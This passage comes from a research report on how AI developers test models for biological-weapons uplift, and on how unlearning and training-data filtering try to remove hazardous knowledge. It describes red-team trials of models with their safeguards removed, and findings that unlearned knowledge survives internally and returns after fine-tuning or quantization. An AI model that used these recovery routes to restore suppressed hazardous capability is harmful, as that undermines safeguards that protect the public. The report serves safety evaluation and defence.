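In a related test by SecureBio, a model works alone to reproduce published AI tools for biology from the scientific papers that describe them. One version of GPT-6.2 Astra achieved between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the tool. Because the papers supply the method, this mostly measures whether a model can turn a description into something that works. A user would need that kind of comprehension from a model that has a search tool but poor recall. However, the work is all on a computer, where a model can run its program, see the error and try again within minutes.

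*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of Anthropic's main exercise for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Teams used the model on one of two research scenarios, and graders marked their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without it.

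No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but often cited work that was only loosely relevant and mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas. The results therefore show that the model saved the teams a lot of time but improved their judgment much less. The time saved is an estimate, since the quoted passages do not compare these teams with others who worked without the model.

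Anthropic's exercise is the hardest of these tests to interpret in terms of recall and comprehension. Much of the time saved may have come from finding and summarizing the literature quickly, which a model with a good search tool can do with little recall. The weak feasibility scores reflect the combined judgment of the model and the people who decided what to submit.

### Known threats and new ones

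OpenAI and Anthropic both use the tests to decide first whether a model could help people produce an existing weapon, and then whether it could help develop a new one.

Anthropic distinguishes two levels of weapons capability, CB-1 and CB-2. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-1 model as one that could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company changed its threshold for new weapons earlier in 2026.

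OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* similarly distinguishes between High (known threats) and Critical (new threats developed by an expert with the model's help). But a model also reaches Critical if, when connected to suitable equipment, it could complete the whole process for a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention, so Critical can include known threats. Sequitur's simulated laboratory is relevant mainly to this second way of reaching Critical.

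The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* divides the risk differently. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers help that raises the expected harm from people with low to medium resources, whether or not the threat is new.

Leading models have already reached the lower levels. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol as High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities and notes that it shares several weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either.

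Decisions about CB-2 have become harder. Anthropic called its judgment about Claude Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models. It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Evidently, a model can be valuable to skilled people well before it can replace the rarest experts.

### Why this is not the line between recall and comprehension

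The lower level does not correspond to recall as closely as the upper level corresponds to comprehension, since nobody can recite a procedure that does not exist yet.

The lower level requires more than recall, because people who follow a known procedure still run into problems that the text does not cover. A baker making a traditional rye loaf still needs someone who understands rye when the dough collapses, and the repair may be new even though the bread is centuries old. Developers therefore use troubleshooting tests to decide whether a model has reached the lower level. If that level required only recall, WMDP or a private test of recitation would be enough.

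How well the model must understand a known procedure also depends on the user, because an expert may need only an accurate text. Both developers' lower thresholds concern people with only a basic technical background, so neither distinguishes experts from novices in this way.

Comprehension matters both for repairing a familiar procedure and for developing something new, but not to the same extent. Repair resembles the near transfer of the dart throwers, who had to adjust to a shallower target. Developing something new takes ideas from several areas and a sense of which combinations might work. A model can be good at repair and poor at development, and current tests suggest that this is roughly true of leading models in biology.

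In OpenAI's newest evidence on this, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards removed, to suggest new biological threats. Turner quotes their overall conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or new threats. Yet the same model scores about 61% on VCT.

The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialized knowledge looking for ideas. A skilled user might get more out of the model by supplying the ideas and asking it to criticize them, so the result is better evidence about a novice hoping for an original idea than about the experts in OpenAI's definition of Critical. The weakness at combining biological ideas may not last, since leading models have recently produced new mathematics.

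### Saturation and what the scores leave out

In its 2025 review of developers' biorisk evaluations, Epoch AI argued that many of the public tests were too easy for leading models. They mostly tested knowledge found in textbooks and papers and left out the practical work that making a weapon also requires. A high score was therefore weak evidence that an amateur could make one. Epoch AI considered the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) more informative than the other public tests because it is harder and closer to laboratory practice.

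Brent and McKelvey also consider the benchmarks inadequate, but draw the opposite conclusion. They think poor tests have hidden a danger that already exists, and want new ones built on their list of what a technical project requires. Epoch objects that a model may pass the tests and still be of little use to an amateur, while Brent and McKelvey object that a model may be of real use while evaluators keep looking for a further ability it doesn't need. Both could be right about different tests, so making every benchmark harder is not enough, and a harder quiz about obscure facts would answer neither objection.

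Anthropic has accepted part of the criticism. In its 2025 defence of its biorisk work, it wrote that evaluators need to know more than how a model does on a quiz. It therefore ran trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan, and specialists marked each plan on how well it handled the key steps and whether it contained critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that such trials still leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

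Its other reply is that a test meant to rule out danger can be much easier than making a weapon. If a model cannot recognize the relevant facts or repair a simple protocol, it is unlikely to guide a novice through a hard one. If the model passes, the developer only has one less reason to think it is safe. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background make a weapon.

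This reasoning works best for a model used on its own. It fails if a user or a search tool can supply the missing ability, as when a model has poor recall but can understand a document it is given. It also doesn't help once every leading model passes the evaluation. The developer's precautions are then justified, but the developer can't tell how much further the risk has risen since.

The lack of a clear standard for the upper threshold, CB-2, is a bigger problem than saturation. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asks what higher number would have changed it. MCNAIR, reviewing the assessment of Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic had apparently added no automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. So the decision depends a good deal on how experts interpret long exercises. Experts can notice subtle failures of judgment that would not show up in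 a multiple-choice score, but without a standard set in advance, outsiders cannot tell how close a model came to the threshold.

None of the published tests scores recall and comprehension separately on the same procedure, although this would be fairly easy to do with harmless material. Evaluators could divide unpublished laboratory protocols into two sets and train an open model on only one of them, until it could recite those protocols. They would then ask the model to correct faults in protocols from both sets, sometimes with the protocol in the prompt and sometimes without. If the model could recite a protocol but not repair it even with the text supplied, it would lack comprehension. If it did badly only on the protocols it had not been trained on, and supplying the text solved the problem, it would have lacked only the text.

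## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

If an evaluation shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, the developer can try unlearning, which means changing the trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, that knowledge. The surest method would be to train a new model without the material, but this is so expensive that researchers have mostly looked for ways to alter the existing one. These methods may remove the wording of a text, the facts in it, or the understanding that would let the model work those facts out again. A model that has lost only one of these can still help someone who wants the hazardous knowledge.

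### Three definitions of success

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, define the aim by what the model outputs:

Pr(*y* reveals *k* | *x*) ≤ ε, while *C*(new model) ≈ *C*(old model)

Here *k* is a piece of knowledge, *x* is any question, *y* is the model's answer and *C* is its ability at everything else. If *k* is the fact that very hot water kills yeast, the model should almost never reveal it, whatever the cook asks, and should still be able to explain how to poach an egg. The bound ε has to be very small because it applies to each answer separately. If ε were 1%, about one answer in 100 could still reveal the fact.

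*SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), uses a more lenient standard. The unlearned model should behave as much as possible like one trained from scratch on everything except the unwanted material. A model that never saw one page of baking advice may have read that hot water kills yeast on a hundred others, or could infer it from what heat does to living cells. The survey's standard allows the model to keep stating the fact, but Kim and colleagues' does not. The lenient standard suits copyright and privacy, where the complaint concerns a particular source, but the source makes no difference when the knowledge is hazardous.

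The third definition concerns the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, count a fact as removed only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, *Y* is the correct answer to a question, and *I* is mutual information, or how much the weights reveal about the answer. Their example is the World Health Organization, founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition works only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. The strictest definition of removal therefore covers arbitrary details that a model has to recall, and leaves out anything it could work out.

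Ren and colleagues also separate methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant to suppress it. After suppression, a model still contains the knowledge but behaves as if it didn't. The survey cites recent findings that many methods intended for removal may in practice only suppress. It suggests that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge. That is plausible while a developer runs the model on its own computers, but much less so once anyone can download the weights and change them.

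### How the main methods work

The oldest approach to unlearning, gradient ascent, runs training backwards. If a model has learned to continue "Tyger Tyger, burning" with "bright", gradient ascent makes "bright" less likely, along with every other correct token in the poem. A probability can always get closer to zero, so the process has no natural end and can continue until the model no longer writes sensible English.

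Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows the process down. If *r* is the passage's current probability divided by its original one, its loss for that passage is

loss = (2/β) ln(1 + *r*^β)

At the start, *r* is 1 and NPO's updates are as strong as gradient ascent's. They weaken as *r* falls. With β set to 0.1, they have dropped to 18% of their initial strength when the passage is ten billion times less likely than before. For a passage of 50 tokens, this only requires each token to become about 37% less likely.

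Developers usually add a second term to either method to penalize changes in the model's behaviour on a "retain set" of ordinary text. Another approach, refusal training, teaches the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the unwanted subject.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method that works inside the model, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). At each of its layers, a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which the later layers build on. RMU changes the weights so that text on the hazardous subject produces meaningless representations. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its two parts as

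forget loss = average of Σ ‖*M*new(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

retain loss = average of Σ ‖*M*new(*t*) − *M*old(*t*)‖²

*M*(*t*) is the representation of token *t*, *u* is a random direction and *c* sets how far to push. The first part pushes the representations of hazardous text towards *u*, the second keeps those of ordinary text where they were, and the coefficient α balances the two.

Some unlearning methods do not change the model's weights. They garble certain questions before the model receives them, adjust its representations during use, or check its answers afterwards. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, such methods preserve general ability but may leave the underlying knowledge intact, while changing the weights risks severely damaging the model's other abilities.

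| Method | What it changes | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent and NPO | The probability of particular words | Wording, and facts when the answer uses those words |
| Refusal training | The response to questions on a subject | The expression of facts |
| RMU | The processing of text on a subject | Facts, and probably some understanding |
| Changes made during use | The question, the representations or the finished answer | The expression of facts |

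None of these methods specifically targets understanding. RMU comes closest, because a model that turns text about bread into noise should also have trouble with a bread recipe that a user pastes in. If so, RMU would give some protection against a user with a search tool, which gradient ascent on a particular text would not, but it would also make the model useless for legitimate baking.

### Forgetting a fact in only one form

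Changing the form of a question, as in the tests of comprehension, also shows what unlearning has reached. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, had two small open models unlearn 200 famous people, among them the novelist Stephen King, and then asked about them in several ways. For Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct answer fell by these proportions:

| Type of question | Gradient ascent | Refusal training | Concept redirection |
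|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 42% | 58% | 71% |
| Fill in the blank | 49% | 34% | 60% |
| Multiple choice | 20% | 6% | 25% |
| Direct question about other people (ideally 0%) | 8% | 48% | 3% |

Refusal training used direct questions and worked best on them. On multiple choice, the chance of a correct answer fell only from 71% to 67%. The last row shows that the method affected questions about people the model was supposed to remember nearly as much as questions about the targets, so the model had largely learned to refuse a type of question.

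Gradient ascent carried over better from one form to another, since it works on running text, but it also did poorly on multiple choice. Ye and colleagues' explanation is that the procedure had made "1947" less likely in sentences about King's birth but had not changed the probability of the letter "A", which was the right response when option A was 1947. The model could still connect King with the year as long as it didn't have to write the year.

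Concept redirection, Ye and colleagues' own method, changes one layer so that one person's name activates the model's representation of another, such as Donald Trump in place of Stephen King. It did best in every row, but the model still kept three-quarters of its original probability of choosing the right option.

An unlearned model can thus fail in the opposite way to a rote learner. Mayer's student Becky could answer only in the form in which she had studied, whereas these models failed mainly in the form in which they had been trained to forget. Kim and colleagues found something similar when questions described invented authors without naming them. RMU reduced the rate at which the model revealed the forgotten facts by only 6.7%, while their own method reduced it by 69.2%. Their method checks each answer against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites it if necessary, but it removes nothing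 from the original model.

Unlearning seems to work better with more varied material. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to make models forget the Harry Potter novels by unlearning either excerpts from the books or textbook-style chapters about them, which another model had written for readers from primary school to PhD level. The chapters gave a better balance between forgetting the novels and keeping general ability than the excerpts did. The test used multiple-choice questions about the stories, which a person could answer without remembering the exact text. A developer who unlearns only the exact text of a hazardous document may likewise leave most of its content in the model.

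### Separate scores for wording and facts

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, built a benchmark that measures the two separately. Models learn a set of BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books and then unlearn them. The first score, for verbatim memorization, gives the model the start of each passage and compares its continuation with the real one:

VerbMem = average of ROUGE(model's continuation, true continuation)

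The second, for knowledge memorization, uses questions about the same texts:

KnowMem = average of ROUGE(model's answer, correct answer)

ROUGE measures how many words two texts share in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 100. In the terms psychologists use for human readers, VerbMem measures memory for exact wording and KnowMem measures roughly the textbase. Neither tests the situation model, because no question requires the language model to use the articles for anything new.

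Lee and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most reduced both kinds of memorization to some degree, but they often damaged the models' general ability and worked poorly when there was a lot of text to remove or when removal requests came one after another.

A later study, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, gives both scores for the news articles:

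| Method | VerbMem | KnowMem | Knowledge the model should keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 22.5 | 53.4 | 42.0 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.3 | 41.8 |

NPO reduced the verbatim score by 99% but the knowledge score by only 35%. The model would have passed a test that checked only for recitation, though it could still answer many of the questions. Some of the remaining 41.3 points on the knowledge score may come from guesses a model could make without having read the articles. NPO also reduced the model's score by 24% on other news articles, which it was supposed to remember, so it did not remove facts very selectively.

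The near-zero verbatim score isn't an entirely good sign either. Any sensible continuation of a news story shares some words with the real one, such as "the" and "said", so it scores above zero. A score of 0.3 suggests that the model produced hardly any normal English when shown the start of an article. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) makes the general objection that MUSE doesn't measure fluency. A model that can no longer write at all would score zero on both measures, as would one that had forgotten perfectly.

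### What remains inside the model

Reisizadeh and colleagues checked whether unlearned facts remained in the models' internal representations. When asked in what year a television presenter had hosted a party for Elton John, a model answered 2004 after unlearning with NPO. The correct answer, 2005, was still recoverable from a layer shortly before the last. Across three benchmarks, models that revealed little of the unlearned material in their answers still held a good deal of it internally.

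They also proved that this can happen in principle. Let *S* be the fact, *R* the representation in the last hidden layer and *Z* the next token, given the text so far, *C*. Under some simplifying assumptions,

*I*(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² Var(μ)

*I*(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ ln(1 + *N*(μ)/τ²)

Here μ is the trace that the fact leaves along one direction of the representation, *N*(μ) measures how much that trace varies from fact to fact, and τ² is the variance of the noise around it. ε describes how strongly the final step, which turns the representation into word probabilities, responds to that direction. Because ε appears only in the first line, unlearning can reduce it to zero, so that the fact has no effect on the next word, without removing any information from the representation. The proof shows that output tests can miss all of this information, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

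In practice, how much information can return matters more than how much remains after unlearning. In the same study, the NPO model's verbatim score later rose again from 0.3 to 41.5 and its knowledge score from 41.3 to 50.1, both roughly three-quarters of the original level. Some of this may not have been left over from before unlearning, since models treated with two other methods ended with verbatim scores well above the original model's 56.3 and so must have learned something new.

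Deeb and Roger had designed a test to rule out that explanation. They used facts that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made sure that nothing in the test could teach the model the answers. They then compared

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

after giving both models the same treatment. For knowledge from ordinary training, the rate was at least 88% with every method they tried, RMU included, as long as the unlearning had not seriously damaged other abilities. A model that had truly lost everything would not score zero on this measure, because it could still guess. If the original model got 75% of four-option questions right, pure guessing would give a rate of 33%. But 88% is far above that, and Deeb and Roger concluded that most of the information had been hidden and not removed.

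They also found that unlearning appeared to work better on facts taught to a model shortly before the experiment. MUSE and several other benchmarks rely on such facts, so their results may overstate how well a method would work on knowledge from a model's original training.

### Forgetting that compression partly undoes

Knowledge can also come back when developers compress a finished model, which they often do to save memory. They store each weight with less precision, as one of only 16 levels in the 4-bit format. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, compressed models after unlearning and retested them. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B on the biology part of WMDP and on MMLU, the test of general knowledge. Guessing gives about 25% on both.

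| Method | WMDP biology | After compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | not tested | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| MANSU (the paper's own method) | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

Unlearning by gradient ascent seemed to work, but compressing the model brought back five points. Sadhu and colleagues attribute this to rounding. Unlearning typically changed each weight by around a millionth, while the values a weight could take in the compressed model were about 840 millionths apart, so rounding erased most of the changes.

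Rounding can't have erased every change, or the model would have scored about 76% again instead of 31%. Some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change moves them to a different level. If the weights are spread evenly between levels, this would happen to about one in 840, or nearly ten million out of 8 billion. The paper cites earlier work in which compression restored as much as 83% of the forgotten knowledge, so the size of the effect evidently varies widely.

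The more serious problem for gradient ascent is its MMLU score of 23.5%, which is no better than guessing. The model had lost practically all its measurable general knowledge along with the biology. MANSU avoids this by changing only the parts of the model that seem to produce the unwanted answers, and it makes each change large enough that rounding doesn't erase it. With the correction for guessing used earlier for WMDP, the share of answers the model knew fell from about 68% to 24% under MANSU. That is real progress, but 24% is still a lot if the answers are dangerous.

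### Savings in relearning

People, too, retain more than they can produce. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorized lists of meaningless syllables, waited until he could no longer recite them, and learned them again. The second time took less work. He called the difference savings:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time

If someone took 20 minutes to memorize a list and 14 minutes to relearn it a month later, the savings are 30%. They retained some memory of the list, even though they could not have recited any of it before relearning.

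The counterpart for a language model is relearning time, the amount of further training it needs to do well on the forgotten material again. Deeb and Roger point out that this number is hard to interpret without a baseline. A model that understands biology will quickly learn a biology text it was never trained on, so quick relearning may reflect comprehension of the subject as well as traces of the text. Ebbinghaus used meaningless syllables to minimize the effect of prior knowledge on his results. For a model, the fairest comparison is with a similar model that was never trained on the material.

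The comparison with human memory also has limits. Ebbinghaus forgot his lists because time passed, whereas a developer changes a model on purpose, often by training it not to give certain answers. Many unlearned models are more like a person who has agreed not to talk about something than one who has forgotten it. Ebbinghaus also had to study a list again to get it back, but in Deeb and Roger's test the model recovered facts it had not been shown again.

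### Two opposite failures

Unlearning can remove a model's ability to recite a text but leave its ability to work out the answer, much as Merullo and colleagues' edit did. If a developer removed the recipe for a rare regional bread, the model could still suggest a plausible one from what it knew about similar breads, and it could certainly help a baker who already had the recipe. This would be a complete success if the standard were a model retrained without the text. It would stop the skilled user in the second hypothesis, who lacks only the text, but do little to stop a novice who needs help with troubleshooting.

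The reverse can also happen: unlearning can harm general understanding while some of the text survives. In the news experiment, gradient ascent with a retain set removed 24% of the knowledge the model was meant to keep but left 40% of the verbatim score. Zhu and colleagues measured the damage to knowledge close to the target by using RMU on Mistral 7B. The model's WMDP biology score fell from 67.5% to 30.9%, and its score on ordinary college biology fell from 72.9% to 60.4%. Students and doctors would notice the loss in college biology more than someone who wanted only a surviving passage, who would not notice it at all.

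Such damage depends on the model and the settings. On Llama 3 8B, Zhu and colleagues got a similar drop in WMDP biology, from 71.0% to 27.8%, and college biology lost less than two points. They had searched for the best settings for each model. Atil and colleagues, who also tested RMU, found that it hardly changed the overall result on three of four models. Their measure multiplies forgetting by retained ability, after correcting both for guessing:

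*S* = forgetting × retained ability

With RMU, Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 0.29 and Qwen2.5 7B at 0.30, while Mistral 7B rose from 0.28 to 0.40. Atil and colleagues' own version raised Mistral to 0.43, but Llama fell to 0.00, almost certainly because its general knowledge had dropped to the level of guessing. Older methods often fail this way. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on invented authors in which several gradient-ascent and refusal methods scored above 0.8 out of 1 for forgetting but exactly zero for usefulness.

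None of these studies tests whether a model that has unlearned a procedure can still troubleshoot it. WMDP tests recall of facts, MUSE tests recall of text and facts, and MMLU covers so many subjects that damage to one may not show. A model could pass all three tests and still troubleshoot as well as it did before unlearning.

### Models built for removal

Removal is hard partly because training mixes everything together. The same weights store the poem, the recipe and the rules of English grammar. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, keep them partly apart from the start. Their design, called NULLs, gives each source of text its own small set of units within the model:

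1. In each layer, 500 "backbone" units are active for every text, and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units is available for storing details.
2. The title of an article determines, through a random-number generator, which 100 of the sink units are active when the model trains on it.
3. Details that appear only in that article end up mainly in its sink units. The backbone gets the same lesson, but training on other articles keeps disturbing it, so the sinks learn the detail first and leave the backbone little to learn.
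4. Knowledge that many articles share builds up in the backbone.
5. To unlearn an article, the developer switches off its sink units or sets their weights to zero.

Two articles share only one or two sink units per layer on average, since each uses 100 out of 8,000. Removing one article therefore has little effect on the others.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. They measured its knowledge with a truth ratio, which divides the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, adjusted for length. A ratio above 1 means the model favours the correct answer. When they switched off an article's sinks, the ratio dropped to near zero for most of the facts found only in that article, while facts that also appeared elsewhere survived. The results closely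 matched those of a model retrained without the article. NPO and gradient ascent damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

In a second experiment, the Harry Potter books were one source among 5,001. The model continued the first line of the series with Hogwarts and Dudley when the books' sinks were on, and with text about a city council when they were off. The experiment also included a model that had never seen the books, a baseline that tests of relearning usually lack. NULLs relearned the books at about the same rate as this baseline, so its savings were close to zero. A standard model that had unlearned the books with NPO recovered them within ten training steps. The NULLs design did not measurably reduce general ability, averaging 56.0% on four standard tests against 55.5% for an ordinary model.

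Some facts that appeared in only one article survived that article's removal. The retrained model also got them right, so they could be inferred from related articles or general knowledge. Even a nearly perfect method of removing sources therefore doesn't fix the first of the two failures. For hazardous knowledge, NULLs would work best on a procedure described in a single document and worst on advice repeated in hundreds of ordinary laboratory guides. It would remove the rare text that a skilled user might want but keep much of the general know-how that a novice needs.

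Grouping documents by subject, as with the Harry Potter books, would remove more, but the developer has to choose the groups before training. Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for requests that don't match a group. They also haven't tested much larger models or checked whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. If it does, a developer could switch the hazardous group on for approved researchers and off for everyone else without training two models.

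## What filtering the training data can prevent

A developer can remove hazardous material from the training data instead of trying to make a trained model forget it. A model that was never trained on a set of instructions has no stored copy to suppress. But the developer has to find those instructions among hundreds of millions of documents and decide how much other writing on the same subject to remove with them.

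### How filtering works

To keep a rare regional bread recipe out of a model, a developer would go through these steps:

1. Decide what to exclude, and collect examples of texts that should go and similar texts that should stay.
2. Score every document in the training data for how likely it is to contain the excluded material, using a list of telltale words, a small language model trained on the examples, or both.
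3. Remove the documents that score above a chosen threshold, and usually add other text to make up the difference.
4. Train a model from scratch on what is left. Researchers also train a second model on the unfiltered data for comparison.
5. Test both models on the excluded subject and on ordinary abilities.

Two numbers describe how well the filter sorts documents:

catch rate = target documents removed / all target documents

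precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

Suppose 1,000 of a million documents contain the recipe, and the filter catches 98% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 980 copies of the recipe along with 9,990 other documents, so only about 9% of the documents it removes contain the recipe. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 remaining copies but remove more harmless text.

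Even an imperfect filter can prevent recitation. Models recite passages with many copies in the training data far more often than passages with few, so cutting a passage from 1,000 copies to 20 should make exact recall much less likely. The remaining copies are a bigger problem in large models, which need fewer repetitions to memorize a passage.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The most detailed public test of filtering for hazardous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit group, and the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. Most of the text came from about 410 million web documents. A shorter final stage of training used more scientific writing.

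The filter targeted the kind of knowledge covered by the biology questions in WMDP, which is related to hazards but safe to publish, rather than truly dangerous information. A language model extracted 6,178 specialist terms from papers on these subjects, and the filter flagged any document containing at least two of them. The "strong" filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of those in the final training stage. The "weak" filter treated the web documents the same way, but in the final stage it sent flagged documents to a trained classifier for review and removed only 5.0% of all documents in that stage.

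Building and running the filter took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, even when the researchers used the classifier throughout.

O'Brien and colleagues also made the WMDP test harder to pass by guessing. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, and three other models could answer almost a third of them without seeing the question. They removed those questions. In a second version of the test, they never showed the model the four options together and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer.

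| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| WMDP biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

Random guessing scores 25% on the first three tests. With the usual correction for guessing, filtering reduced the share of multiple-choice answers the model knew from 24% to between 12% and 14%. When the options were hidden, the share fell from 15% to almost nothing. The filtered models may have answered some of the multiple-choice questions using knowledge of general biology or leftover clues in the options.

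The unfiltered model had learned only about a quarter of the answers, so the filter had little to prevent. Leading models score far higher on WMDP, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same filter would work as well for them.

The filtered models also resisted later retraining, which is important for models whose weights anyone can download. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related biology text, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this is still not very much training. But the filtered models did better than the unlearned models in the previous section, which often kept most of the information they were supposed to have forgotten.

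Adding false information to the training data did not improve on filtering. The researchers had a language model rewrite the specialist papers with errors and included the altered papers in the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because any text with biology vocabulary made the answers easier to guess.

### Using a text the model has never learned

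O'Brien and colleagues then gave their models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of specialist papers, both with and without the abstract. Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. They lacked the stored knowledge but could use it when the abstract supplied it. This is comprehension without recall, the reverse of the case in this report's title and the last of the four combinations in the first section.

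The test required only modest comprehension, because the researchers had asked for questions that a nonexpert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. Finding a fact in a text is much easier than working out why a procedure failed. Nobody has published a test of whether a filtered model can troubleshoot a specialist procedure it is given. But these models kept nearly all their general knowledge, and a more capable model filtered in the same way would presumably keep much of its ability to reason about biology.

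In the bread example from the first section, an assistant that recited the rare regional recipe raised the professional baker's chance of success from 18% to 90%. Filtering out the recipe returns that chance to 18%. But suppose the assistant also has a search tool that finds the recipe in three-quarters of the cases where the baker would not have found it alone. The baker's chance of having the recipe then rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance of success rises from 18% to 72%, which restores most of the uplift that filtering removed.

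A beginner who wants to bake an ordinary white loaf will hardly notice that the training data was filtered, because the assistant uses general knowledge of yeast and flour to help when a loaf fails.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a hazardous text, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little. This argument is good when the user is skilled and knows what to look for, but weaker when the user is a novice, because a model can also choose the search terms, tell good sources from bad ones and explain what it finds.

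If a model was not trained on a text, access to the text depends on whoever holds copies, such as journals, archives, laboratories and companies. Filtering adds little protection if the text is on the open web and the model can search it. If the only copies are in a restricted database, leaving them out of the training data keeps the model from giving their contents to everyone. But a single leak could undo much of this benefit, since anyone with the document could paste it into a model and ask for help.

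A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also restrict and monitor what the search tool retrieves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) argues that filtering would make such monitoring easier, because a model that doesn't know a subject has to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring program more text to check. These controls don't help with a model that someone has downloaded and runs privately.

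Developers can also add a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text, much as RMU does. In *Deep Ignorance*, this stopped models from answering even when they had the abstract, though no combination of safeguards withstood every test. The safeguard also prevents the model from discussing the subject with legitimate users.

### Inferring what was left out

A model might also work out a missing fact from evidence in the remaining documents. Removing every sentence that says hot water kills yeast would still leave stories of flat loaves, advice to let boiled water cool, and biology lessons about heat and cells.

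*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiments on whether models can infer facts that no training example states, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one experiment, a model was trained on the distances between "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No training example named the city, but distances to a few known places are enough to identify a location, in this case Paris. After training, the model could often say that the city was Paris, that it was in France and what people there commonly ate, even though the distances were not in its prompt and it did not write out any reasoning.

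In other tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could later identify whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, could sometimes give the rule connecting them, in this case dividing by three and rounding down. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both, but Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated patterns.

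These tasks were easier than recovering filtered knowledge in two ways. The model received about 5,000 examples for each unknown city, all consistent with the same answer, while real evidence about a missing fact may be sparse and contradictory. The model had also already learned about Paris and only had to connect it to a new label, whereas a model trained without a recipe would have to reconstruct the recipe.

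Later work extends the finding to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training data to interpret later examples. It also describes research in which models trained to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour without having been told what it was. The experiment with removable Wikipedia articles in the previous section is closer to real filtering. A model retrained without an article still got right some facts that had appeared only in that article.

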